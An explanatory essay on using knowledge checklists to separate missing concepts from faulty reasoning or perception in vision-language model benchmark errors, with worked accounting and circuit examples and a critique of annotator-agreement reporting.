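# Knowledge checklists for telling missing concepts from faulty reasoning in vision-language models

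## Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can, for example, answer questions about a photograph, a chart or a page of accounts. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Each question has an image, a text and a reference answer, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Accuracy does not show why the model got the other questions wrong. The knowledge checklist is a method for finding out whether missing knowledge was the cause. It breaks a benchmark question into the concepts needed to solve it, which are pieces of general knowledge such as definitions or laws. The model then answers a separate question about each concept.

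*MMMU*, the Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning benchmark (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), is the standard example of a benchmark that needs such a method. It contains about 11,500 questions with images from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, in 30 subjects from accounting to music. About 94% are multiple-choice. By design, the questions test perception, knowledge and reasoning together, which makes them demanding and the scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7%, where random guessing gives 23.9%. College seniors, working in their own subjects with textbooks, scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on a subset of 900 questions.

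The best models have since caught up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard for a harder version of the benchmark, with 90.64% on September 1, 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89%. MMMU is therefore no longer very useful for ranking the best models, but even they miss about one question in ten. Smaller models miss far more, and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision scores only 38.82% on the Vals AI leaderboard.

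### One question, four ways to fail

One of MMMU's accounting questions shows an adjusted trial balance, a table of a company's account balances at the end of a period, and asks what retained earnings the company should report. Retained earnings are the profits a company has kept instead of paying out. The solution adds the period's net income to the retained earnings balance in the table and subtracts dividends. Revenue is $74,000 and the three expenses total $52,400, so net income is $21,600. The company should therefore report $4,200 + $21,600 − $8,000 = $17,800.

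GPT-4V answered $19,600 and added that none of the options matched. Its working, which Yue and colleagues print in full, uses the right method and the right net income. But it starts from $6,000, the table's figure for salaries payable, instead of $4,200, which is two lines lower. This is a failure of perception, the step of extracting from the image the facts needed to answer the question.

A model might read every figure correctly but not know that dividends come out of retained earnings. It would then add 4,200 and 21,600 and answer $25,800 because it lacks a concept. Another model might know what dividends do, and explain it correctly if asked, but leave out the subtraction while working through the problem. It would also answer $25,800, but because of a failure in reasoning, the step from perceived facts and known concepts to the answer. Nobody could tell which model had which problem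 from the answers alone.

A fourth possible cause is a composition failure, in which the model can handle each part of a question separately but not all of them together. A model might find the $4,200 when asked for that line alone, explain dividends correctly, and do the sum without error when someone types in the figures, yet still get the whole question wrong. This looks much like faulty reasoning, and it takes further tests to tell the two apart.

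Multiple-choice scoring also hides the number a model reached. Neither $19,600 nor $25,800 is among the four options, so the letter a model picks can't show that it arrived at either one. When a response contained no valid choice, Yue and colleagues' scoring procedure picked an option at random, which gave a model that had misread the table a one-in-four chance of getting credit for the question.

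### Why the cause matters

The cause of a wrong answer matters because different causes call for different remedies. For missing knowledge, Yue and colleagues recommend training data richer in specialist material. A developer could also add retrieval, which lets the model look up facts when it answers. Neither remedy helps much if the model already has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them. A model that misreads $4,200 as $6,000 needs more accurate visual perception, which training on accounting theory won't provide.

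Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *WE-MATH*, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, put the difficulty into a formula. For a problem that needs k concepts, they multiply the probabilities of solving k sub-problems, one per concept, and multiply the result by a factor for reasoning:

P(solving the problem) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × P(reason)

On a problem with four concepts, a model with a 90% chance of solving each sub-problem and a reasoning factor of 0.8 succeeds about 52% of the time, since 0.9⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 0.52. A model that never fails a sub-problem but has a reasoning factor of 0.52 does equally well. The formula is crude because it treats the sub-problems as independent, but it shows that many mixtures of knowledge and reasoning produce the same score. More knowledge would raise only the first model's score.

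Qiao and colleagues also have some evidence that missing concepts and faulty reasoning are different problems. They had experts split multi-step problems into one-step sub-problems and gave models both. If a model failed the whole problem and at least one sub-problem, they called the failure "insufficient knowledge". If it failed the whole problem but solved every sub-problem, they called it "inadequate generalization". They then wrote short descriptions of 67 mathematical concepts and supplied the relevant ones with each problem. "Insufficient knowledge" failures fell significantly, but "inadequate generalization" did not noticeably improve. Without the descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4o had failed 244 of 525 multi-step problems, and 80 of those failures, roughly a third, were "inadequate generalization".

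### Reading the model's working

The obvious way to find the cause of an error is to have someone read the model's response. Yue and colleagues asked expert annotators to do this for 150 randomly chosen GPT-4V errors. The annotators attributed 35% to perception, 29% to lack of knowledge and 26% to reasoning. In most of the rest, the model misunderstood the question's text or refused to answer. A few came from faulty annotations or from scoring software that extracted the answer wrongly.

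Sometimes a model's written explanation shows why its answer is wrong. When asked for the equilibrium interest rate in a graph of credit card borrowing, GPT-4V wrote that the equilibrium lies where supply and demand cross, but then gave 9% when the curves cross at 8%. The response states the concept correctly, and a reader can easily check the misreading against the graph.

Other cases are much less clear. In a music question, GPT-4V had to name the interval between two notes. It misread G and E flat as F and D, and answered "major sixth" instead of "minor sixth". It also wrongly claimed that another option, the compound perfect fourth, does not exist in music theory. The annotators labeled the error as both perception and lack of knowledge. But F to D is a major sixth, so GPT-4V's answer is correct for the notes as it misread them. Its gap in knowledge was real but probably did not contribute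 to the wrong answer.

In a finance question about the optimal portfolio of risky assets, the error label itself is doubtful. GPT-4V chose the point where the capital allocation line touches the curve of possible portfolios, which is the usual textbook definition. The annotators called this a reasoning error because another point further along the line offers a higher return at the same Sharpe ratio (the extra return per unit of risk). But if the Sharpe ratio is the same, risk has risen in proportion to the extra return, so that point is no better by this measure. GPT-4V may have misread the graph, or the answer key may be wrong, and the annotators' explanation does not show which.

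Wrong answers are hard to attribute partly because the error categories overlap. In one computer science question, a double circle in a diagram marked an "accept state", a state in which an abstract machine accepts its input. GPT-4V detected the double circles but did not interpret them correctly, which could count as an error of perception or of knowledge. Yue and colleagues reasonably count such cases as lack of knowledge, but a different convention would have moved some of the 29% of errors in that category into the 35% classed as perceptual. Annotators also rely on the model's written explanation, which may be incomplete and may not match how the model reached its answer.

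### Asking further questions instead

The alternative is to put more questions to the model and see which ones it can answer. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, did this for everyday photographs (VQA stands for visual question answering). They took questions that require some reasoning, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", and had crowdworkers write simpler questions about what the picture shows, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" The result was a set of 238,000 sub-questions. Each pairing of a main question with a sub-question has four possible outcomes, and for Pythia, a leading model of 2018, they came out as follows:

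| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main question right | 50.05% | 19.73% |
| Main question wrong | 17.40% | 12.83% |

In 19.73% of cases, Pythia got the main question right but failed on a visual fact that should have supported the answer, so even a correct answer may not rest on the right visual facts. In another 17.40%, it got the visual fact right but the main question wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues read these cases as clear failures of reasoning, because the model had already seen what it needed. In support, they showed other workers the sub-questions and their answers without the image. At least two out of three workers could then answer 89.3% of the main questions, compared with 52% when they had neither the image nor the sub-questions.

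This is good evidence that the sub-questions contain enough visual information, but the workers already knew that yellow bananas are ripe. A model that sees yellow bananas and calls them unripe may have reasoned badly, or it may never have learned what a ripe banana looks like. Sub-questions about visible details such as colour test perception, so they cannot distinguish missing knowledge from faulty reasoning.

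Qiao and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge because they split their problems by concept. But each sub-problem still includes an image, so a model can fail one because it misjudged an angle in the figure, and the failure then counts as "insufficient knowledge". In their own analysis of GPT-4o's errors, visual errors were the second most common type, after knowledge errors.

### The checklist in outline

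In *VisualPuzzles*, Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing test of knowledge, one that does not depend on the picture, and called it "knowledge concept checklists". The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, released the work in April 2025 and published it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. In their lay summary for the conference, they write that many existing tests mix specialized knowledge with reasoning. Their main aim was to build a benchmark of puzzles that need little specialist knowledge, and they used the checklists to show that the puzzles need less of it than MMMU does.

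The method starts with a checklist, which Song and colleagues had GPT-4o write. Given a benchmark question and its solution, GPT-4o listed the concepts required and wrote a short question about each, with an answer key. These concept questions must not contain details from the original question. Next, people check the list, removing unnecessary or repetitive questions, adding missing ones and correcting wrong answer keys. Finally, the model under test answers the concept questions, and its knowledge accuracy is the share it gets right.

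For the trial balance, a checklist might ask what retained earnings are, how a company calculates net income and how dividends affect retained earnings. These are general questions that a model can answer without seeing the table. The question about dividends would distinguish the two imaginary models that both answered $25,800, because only one of them knows the answer.

A fourth question might be whether the retained earnings in an adjusted trial balance are the balance before or after the period's profit. GPT-4V seems to have been unsure, since it wrote that the opening balance was not given and then assumed that the figure in the table was the opening balance. The assumption happened to be right, so the annotators had no reason to mention it, but a concept question would have tested it directly.

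If a model gets a benchmark question wrong and also fails one of that question's concept questions, this suggests missing knowledge. If it passes all the concept questions, the cause is probably perception, reasoning or composition, but the checklist alone is not enough to identify which.

Song and colleagues counted concept questions and compared models' knowledge accuracy with their benchmark accuracy, so their results concern whole benchmarks, not the cause of any single wrong answer. Extending the method to single answers is natural but more demanding. As the music question shows, a model can lack a concept and still go wrong for another reason. Conversely, if the checklist omits a concept that the solution needs, a model without that concept can pass every question on the list, and its ignorance will look like faulty reasoning.

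## Turning a benchmark question into concept questions

To produce the checklists, Song and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to act as an exam writer preparing a knowledge test. The prompt's four steps are to analyze the image, question and solution; list the individual concepts needed; write a free-response question on the definition of each; and put everything into JSON.

Most of this is sensible. Listing the concepts before writing any questions lets a person compare the list with the solution, and the ban on details from the benchmark question keeps a concept question from becoming a piece of it. The free-response format also helps, because a model can't guess from a set of options. *CORE* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train models to apply mathematical concepts, tested models on 1,110 multiple-choice questions about concepts from an algebra textbook. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small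 mathematics model, answered 74% correctly, but only 46% when it had to be right with the options in their original order and in three reshuffled orders. Any model that sometimes guesses will do worse on four tries than on one, but the order of the options has nothing to do with the concept.

Song and colleagues give one example concept question from each benchmark. The MMMU example is "Explain the Arbitrage Pricing Theory (APT) model and its purpose in finance." According to the answer key, APT estimates an asset's expected return from its sensitivity to various macroeconomic factors, whereas a rival model relies on a single market index. The VisualPuzzles example is "What is the definition of distance in a geometric context?", and the answer is that distance measures the space between two points.

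The contrast fits the paper's finding that MMMU needs more specialist knowledge, with 3.9 concept questions per benchmark question compared with 1.1 for the other benchmark. But both examples are weak diagnostic tools. A model could match the APT answer key without knowing the theory's formula, which adds a reward for each factor to the risk-free rate of return. If the benchmark question calls for a calculation, the concept question tests the wrong part of the theory. The question about distance is weak because a current model is very unlikely to fail it.

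### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark question shows a circuit diagram. An 18-volt battery drives a current through a 4-ohm resistor and then through a 6-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor side by side. How much power does the 3-ohm resistor dissipate as heat?

The standard solution starts with the side-by-side pair, which acts like a single 2-ohm resistor because 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. The total resistance is therefore 4 + 2 = 6 ohms, and the current is 18/6 = 3 amperes. The voltage across the pair is 3 × 2 = 6 volts, so the 3-ohm resistor dissipates 6²/3 = 12 watts.

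Song and colleagues' steps might lead to this checklist:

| Concept question | Answer key |
| --- | --- |
| What does it mean for two resistors to be in series or in parallel? | In series, the same current flows through one and then the other. In parallel, both connect the same two points, so the voltage across them is the same. |
| How do you find the combined resistance of resistors in series and in parallel? | In series, add the resistances. In parallel, add their reciprocals and take the reciprocal of the sum. |
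| What is Ohm's law? | The voltage across a resistor equals the current through it times its resistance. |
| How does the power a resistor dissipates depend on voltage and resistance? | It equals the square of the voltage across that resistor, divided by its resistance. |

A model can answer all four concept questions without seeing the diagram, and none of them contains a number from it. But someone else could easily have written a different list for the same benchmark question.

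### How finely to divide the concepts

The question about combined resistance contains two questions. A model that can add resistances in series but lacks the rule for parallel ones would get it half right, and a grader would have to decide how to score that. Splitting it gives a list of five questions.

The questions could be split further, into ones like "What is a volt?" and "What is a reciprocal?", but hardly any model would fail these, so they would only raise scores. A model that lacks only the parallel rule scores 80% on the list of five, and would score 93% with ten such questions added. A single broad question, such as "How do you analyze a circuit with series and parallel resistors?", covers everything, but a wrong answer gives little information about what is missing. How the questions are divided also affects Song and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, which relies on counting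 concept questions.

*Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026), a proposal for modeling what learners know, offers a useful check for questions that are too narrow. Knowledge that applies across various types of problem is probably a general concept and not trivia about one problem. The parallel rule easily meets this test, but a rule about what happens when a 4-ohm resistor comes before a parallel pair does not. The check doesn't catch questions that are too broad. A reasonable way to handle those is to split a question whenever a model could plausibly know one half without the other.

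### More than one way to the answer

An alternative to the standard solution uses Kirchhoff's laws, under which the total current entering a junction equals the total leaving it and the voltages around any loop sum to zero. If the 6-ohm resistor carries a current i, the 3-ohm resistor carries 2i, because the voltage across both is the same, and the 4-ohm resistor carries the total, 3i. Going around the loop gives 18 = 4 × 3i + 6 × i, so i is 1 ampere. The 3-ohm resistor therefore carries 2 amperes and dissipates 2² × 3 = 12 watts.

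This solution never uses the formula for combined resistance. A model that knows Kirchhoff's laws but not that formula could still solve the problem, but it would fail a concept question. If it misread the 4-ohm resistor as 9 ohms and got the wrong answer, the checklist would indicate missing knowledge when the cause was perception.

*A Theory of Understanding* (2026) describes the general case mathematically. Each rule leads from a set of prerequisites to a new concept, and two minds with the same starting points can reach the same concept through different rules. The natural remedy for checklists is to write one list per reasonable solution. A model then has the required knowledge if it passes every question on at least one list. This takes more work, and the writers may still miss a solution.

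Multiple-choice questions allow still more ways to reach an answer. Song and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking switched on, started from the answer options on 70.7% of MMMU questions. It used them to rule out unlikely answers, often without explicitly solving the problem. A checklist based on the standard solution doesn't fully cover the knowledge needed to rule out options.

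Another problem arises when the benchmark gives an answer but no working. Song and colleagues' prompt has a slot for the solution, but their instructions to annotators say the answer comes with an "optional explanation". GPT-4o therefore probably had to work out some of the solutions itself. Knowing the answer helps, but GPT-4o gets only 69.1% of MMMU right, so some of its solutions are likely to be wrong.

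A separate step can produce the missing working. For *KLEAR*, a project that generates Korean exam questions with controlled knowledge requirements, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 questions with their answers and had it write the solutions. They then removed the stated answers from 150 of these solutions and asked GPT-5.4 to answer the questions using them. It got all 150 right, compared with 118 without the solutions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that every step is true. A solution can reach 12 watts through a false principle, and a checklist based on it would test models on that principle.

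### What the generator does not know

A model that writes a checklist may well leave out concepts it lacks. This is a particular problem for Song and colleagues because GPT-4o wrote their checklists and is also one of the models they evaluated. The checklists could therefore fail to test for concepts that GPT-4o lacks. GPT-4o's answers would also tend to match the answer keys it wrote, giving it an advantage over other models.

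Models can also underestimate how specialized a concept is. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and human annotators rate the level of knowledge each question required. The model tended to choose "school-level" where the annotators chose "specialized professional". A generator with the same tendency could treat a specialist concept as too obvious to list.

The answer keys carry a subtler risk. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), all the models tested accepted 69 definitions that the researchers had deliberately falsified. Of these, 62 had structural changes, such as the removal of a part. One definition described an interactive system in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", but omitted the crucial detail that the interaction is between the user and the system. In another case, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 supplied the missing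 part in its reasoning and still rated the incomplete definition as correct.

The same thing could easily happen with the circuit. A key that says "power equals voltage squared divided by resistance" omits that the voltage must be the one across that resistor. A model that uses the battery's 18 volts instead of the 6 volts across the resistor would get 18²/3 = 108 watts, but its definition of power would still match the key.

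A partial remedy is to draw the concepts from a reference text and use different models to write and screen the questions. Gao and colleagues took 236 concept descriptions from their algebra textbook and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate roughly 1,200 quiz questions on them. They then discarded the 90 questions that GPT-4o confidently rated fair or poor. Because the concepts come from a textbook, the list does not depend on what a model can recall. But two models can miss the same error, as the 69 false definitions show.

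It also helps to write out the knowledge in full before generating questions. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 state the rules and facts behind each exam question, how they relate, and what to exclude. With these statements, 1.9% of the new questions required outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% without them, even though the instructions in both cases were to use only the knowledge in the original question. Song and colleagues ask for a list of concepts in their prompt, and an entry could be as brief as "Ohm's law". Asking for a full sentence about each concept would make omissions easier to catch.

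### Questions that give too much away

A concept question can give away part of the solution. "What is the combined resistance of a 6-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor in parallel?" is the first step of the standard solution. "Why should you combine the parallel resistors before finding the total current?" contains no numbers, but it reveals which step comes first. A model that is given either question before the benchmark question may correctly answer a problem it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

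Kim and colleagues instructed their generator not to state or paraphrase the underlying knowledge in the questions, but some questions still did. When the generator revised faulty questions, the new faults it introduced were most often leaks of that knowledge or shortcuts to the answer.

A concept question can also be too vague. "What is Ohm's law?" reveals none of the solution, but it doesn't test whether a model knows which voltage to use. The further a concept question is from the benchmark question, the less a correct answer shows about whether the model has the knowledge that the solution needs.

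### Defining a concept and using it

Song and colleagues ask for definitions, which are fairly easy to grade and take little reasoning to give. However, a model might recite a definition it cannot use.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and asked seven models to define each one. They then gave the models three kinds of task that used the same concepts:

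- **Classification:** deciding whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- **Generation:** producing an example that meets extra constraints, such as including a particular word.
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, they still failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, but Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean performance no better than chance.

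In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" as rhymes. When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures "potemkins". They argue that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Models can fail in other ways, so a test that works for people may not work for models.

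This is a serious problem for knowledge checklists. A checklist that asks only for definitions may credit a model with concepts it can't reliably use, and the model's later errors will look like faulty reasoning. Qwen2-VL, one of the VLMs that Song and colleagues also evaluated, had the worst results, with errors on 62% of the generation tasks for concepts it had defined correctly.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes the study on the grounds that students also memorize definitions they can't apply. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how people would have scored. The post also halves all three error rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the one for classification. The generation figures for individual models are rough because each model gave only one response per concept.

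I think the difficulty of the tasks is a bigger concern for anyone writing a checklist.

To show that it could use Pareto optimality, a model had to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. For the psychological biases, it had to write an example that showed two biases and avoided a third. Someone who understands these concepts well could still make mistakes on such tasks, so a failure does not always mean that the model doesn't understand the concept.

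Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a language model contains many parallel mechanisms, and that those it uses to explain a concept may be separate from those it uses to apply it. When GPT-4o fails to rhyme, the right mechanism may be missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by another, and we can't tell which from its behavior alone. They cite an experiment on balancing parentheses in which unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A model that fails to use a concept may therefore still have it in some form.

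### Later evidence

Gao and colleagues ran something close to a checklist in reverse, starting with algebra exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors and then asking it to describe the concept involved. It usually did so accurately. For example, it correctly stated the rational root theorem, which restricts the numerator and denominator of any fraction that solves certain equations. But when a problem swapped the numerator and denominator, GPT-4o didn't detect the swap. A definitions-only checklist would not have classed these errors as missing knowledge. Gao and colleagues give no exact count, so their result is better evidence that a model can state a concept but fail to apply it than of how often this happens.

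Kim and colleagues offer better-controlled evidence, though only for text. They built sets of questions that require the same knowledge but differ in how hard it is to apply. In the easier version, a model must judge whether a case meets the condition of one rule. In the harder version, two or more rules compete and the model must decide which one governs the case. On 30 matched sets, the score of the Korean model A.X K1 fell from 51.7% on the easier version to 21.7% on the harder one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 93.3% to 81.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both. On these questions, the gap between knowing and applying is much smaller in the best models, but some recent models still have it.

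With VLMs, the image adds another complication. In one task from *PolyReal*, a polymer science benchmark, models rank surfaces by how strongly they repel water, using pictures of droplets.

In *PolyReal* (2026), o3 and GPT-5 both gave the reverse of the correct order. *PolyReal* attributes this to a superficial understanding of the contact angle, the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. But the models may instead have misread the pictures, as with the sub-problems in *WE-MATH*.

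A model's ability to use a concept in words can differ from its ability to use it in images, and either can be weaker. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes VLMs whose vision and language components each represent the concept of a zebra, while the combined model fails to detect one because its training never paired the two. The models in *Modal Aphasia* (2025) learned to draw made-up visual concepts accurately but could not describe them accurately in words. A VLM that fails to define a concept may therefore still have it in another form.

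### Adding application questions to the checklist

The circuit checklist could include a short application question for each concept, still without an image:

| Concept | Application question | Answer | What else it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series and parallel | Resistors A and B each connect point X to point Y. Resistor C connects Y to Z. Which two are in parallel? | A and B | Keeping track of a layout |
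| Combined resistance | What is the combined resistance of a 20-ohm and a 5-ohm resistor in parallel? | 4 ohms | Arithmetic with fractions |
| Ohm's law | A 40-ohm resistor carries 0.5 amperes. What is the voltage across it? | 20 volts | Multiplication |
| Power | The voltage across a 10-ohm resistor is 3 volts. How much power does it dissipate? | 0.9 watts | Squaring and division |

These questions would catch a model that can recite the parallel rule but not apply it, though they would miss the model that answered 108 watts, because the power question gives the voltage to use. To catch that error, the power question could be: "A 10-ohm and a 20-ohm resistor are in series with a 9-volt battery. How much power does the 10-ohm resistor dissipate?" The current is 9/30 = 0.3 amperes and the voltage across the 10-ohm resistor is 3 volts, so the answer is again 0.9 watts. A model that uses the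 full 9 volts gets 8.1 watts.

But this is now a small version of the benchmark question. It requires three of the four concepts and a plan for combining them, so a model could have every concept and still fail. Counting that failure as missing knowledge would repeat the mistake that the checklist is supposed to prevent.

A better compromise is to ask about the condition without requiring the calculation: "Two resistors are in series with a 9-volt battery. Can you find the power in one of them by squaring 9 and dividing by its resistance? Explain why." The correct answer is no, because the two resistors share the 9 volts. The question still takes a little reasoning, and its wording hints at the mistake, but it tests the missing knowledge quite directly.

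Even a good set of application questions leaves out knowledge of how to proceed, such as simplifying the parallel pair first and then working back to its voltage. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote short paragraphs to help with problems in mathematics, science and programming, without revealing answers or intermediate calculations. Paragraphs about procedure generally helped models more than paragraphs of facts. Song and colleagues exclude problem-solving techniques from their checklists, so a model that lacks this knowledge will appear to reason badly.

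Definition and application scores are best kept separate. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can identify people's mental states and then use them to predict behavior. It subtracts accuracy on the second task from accuracy on the first, but also reports both accuracies, because a gap near zero can mean that a model does well on both tasks or badly on both. The gap can also be large even when knowledge is poor. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a study of simulated market competition, GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried it out in only one of 135 cases.

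When a model defines a concept correctly but fails to apply it, a single application question can't show whether it has a misconception or made a slip, but several questions on the same concept can help. If the model uses the battery's voltage every time, it probably misunderstands what the formula means. If it does so only occasionally, it more likely understands the formula but applies it unreliably. In a related test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's classification contradicted its earlier answer about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, though, because a model with a firm misconception will also answer consistently.

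## Having people check the checklist

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists for 50 questions from MMMU and 50 from VisualPuzzles. The checklists contained about 250 concept questions in total. Two annotators then reviewed the checklists against five criteria. The table shows how a checklist for the circuit question could fail each criterion.

| Criterion | What the annotators check | Example of a failure |
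| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Does the problem really require this concept? | The list includes "What is a capacitor?", but the circuit has no capacitor. |
| Repetition | Does the question duplicate another one? | The list asks both "What is Ohm's law?" and "How are voltage, current and resistance related?" |
| Completeness | Is an important concept missing? | The list has no question about resistors in parallel. |
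| Correctness | Is the answer key right? | The key for parallel resistors adds the reciprocals but forgets to take the reciprocal of the sum. |
| Knowledge versus skills | Does the question test knowledge and not technique? | The list includes "What is a good order of steps for simplifying a circuit?" |

To check completeness, Song and colleagues asked annotators to identify missing questions but did not explicitly ask them to write those questions. They do not report how many the annotators found.

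The necessity criterion makes more sense when applied to the particular solution that the checklist follows. Kirchhoff's laws also solve the circuit, so the formula for combined resistance is not strictly necessary, and an annotator who applied the criterion literally would delete the question about it.

Annotators also need to see the image. Song and colleagues' instructions describe a file containing the benchmark question, the answer and the checklist, but no image, though the annotators may have had the images separately. Without the diagram, an annotator couldn't tell whether the circuit has any resistors in parallel, or whether a question about them belongs on the checklist.

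### What happens to skills

Under the fifth criterion, annotators remove any question about technique. If a model knows all four concepts on the circuit list but not the method, its failure therefore counts as faulty reasoning, even if a short lesson in circuit analysis would fix it.

This is reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but it groups models that don't know a method with models that know it and make a mistake. It may also widen the gap between the benchmarks, since a puzzle that depends mostly on technique will have few questions left on its list. Anyone diagnosing single answers should move the skill questions to a second list and score them separately.

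Knowledge and skills aren't always easy to tell apart. The answer to "How do you find the combined resistance of resistors in parallel?" is a formula, although the question sounds like it is about technique. One workable rule is to count an item as knowledge if its answer is a general statement that is true or false, and as a skill if its answer is advice about what to do next. By this rule, the formula stays on the main list and "start with the parallel pair" goes on the second.

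### What 87.8% agreement means

Song and colleagues report that the two annotators agreed 87.8% of the time, but they don't say which decision this rate covers. It could cover whether to keep each concept question, whether each answer key is right, or all five criteria pooled. It probably doesn't cover a single verdict on each checklist, because if both annotators had judged all 100 checklists, the rate would be a whole-number percentage.

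The figure also makes no allowance for chance. Two annotators who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the questions. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator decided independently but kept the same share of questions as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The guide's rule of thumb is that values above 0.6 are acceptable.

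Suppose the 87.8% refers to decisions to keep or remove a question. If both annotators kept 90% of the questions, they would both keep a question by chance 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both remove it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is then 82%, and kappa is (0.878 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.32. If both kept only half, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.76. For 250 concept questions, the two cases look roughly like this:

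| | Both annotators keep 90% | Both annotators keep 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep the question | 210 | 110 |
| Both remove it | 10 | 110 |
| Only one removes it | 30 | 30 |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.76 |

In the first case, the annotators agreed to remove only 10 of the 40 questions that at least one of them wanted to remove. That would be a poor result for a check meant to find bad questions. In the second case, they agreed on 110 of 140, but the 87.8% figure is consistent with both cases.

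A known weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the decisions are the same. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. The agreement expected by chance was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011. The raters' agreement therefore gives no evidence that they could tell good items from bad ones, though it doesn't show that they were careless.

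Some researchers therefore prefer PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, uses it instead of kappa because its raters approved almost everything. But with two categories, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1. For Song and colleagues' figure, it is 0.76 however many questions the annotators kept, so it can't distinguish the two columns of the table.

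It is better to report the counts themselves. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) is a good model, and has almost the same raw agreement. Its coders agreed on 87.5% of 120 decisions about whether an article was relevant, and about 61% of the articles were. Kappa was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.85. The paper gives the full tables of decisions in an appendix and reports separate results for each pair of coders, one of which had a kappa of only 0.47. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, also recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of where annotators disagree. A checklist would need a separate table of decisions for each criterion.

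The agreement rate does not measure whether the checklist is complete, because annotators can't agree or disagree about a question that isn't there. If both overlook the same gap, the rate stays just as high.

### Finding what is missing

An annotator can check an answer key against a textbook, but to find a concept missing from the checklist, they have to solve the problem and notice what the solution uses. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, describes the same difficulty with precedents missing from a machine-written draft, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the research because nothing in the text points to them.

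The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors, so people who know a subject well may be fairly good at noticing gaps.

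Language models are much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of clinical notes, one accurate and one with a single error, and tested whether they scored the flawed note lower. Across eight designs, where chance would give 0.5, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when one was missing. If a second model replaced the person checking a checklist, it would therefore probably do worst at judging whether the checklist is complete.

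The model did better when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the notes without any. People can check a checklist the same way, by writing out the solution, listing the concept behind each step, and only then looking for each concept among the questions.

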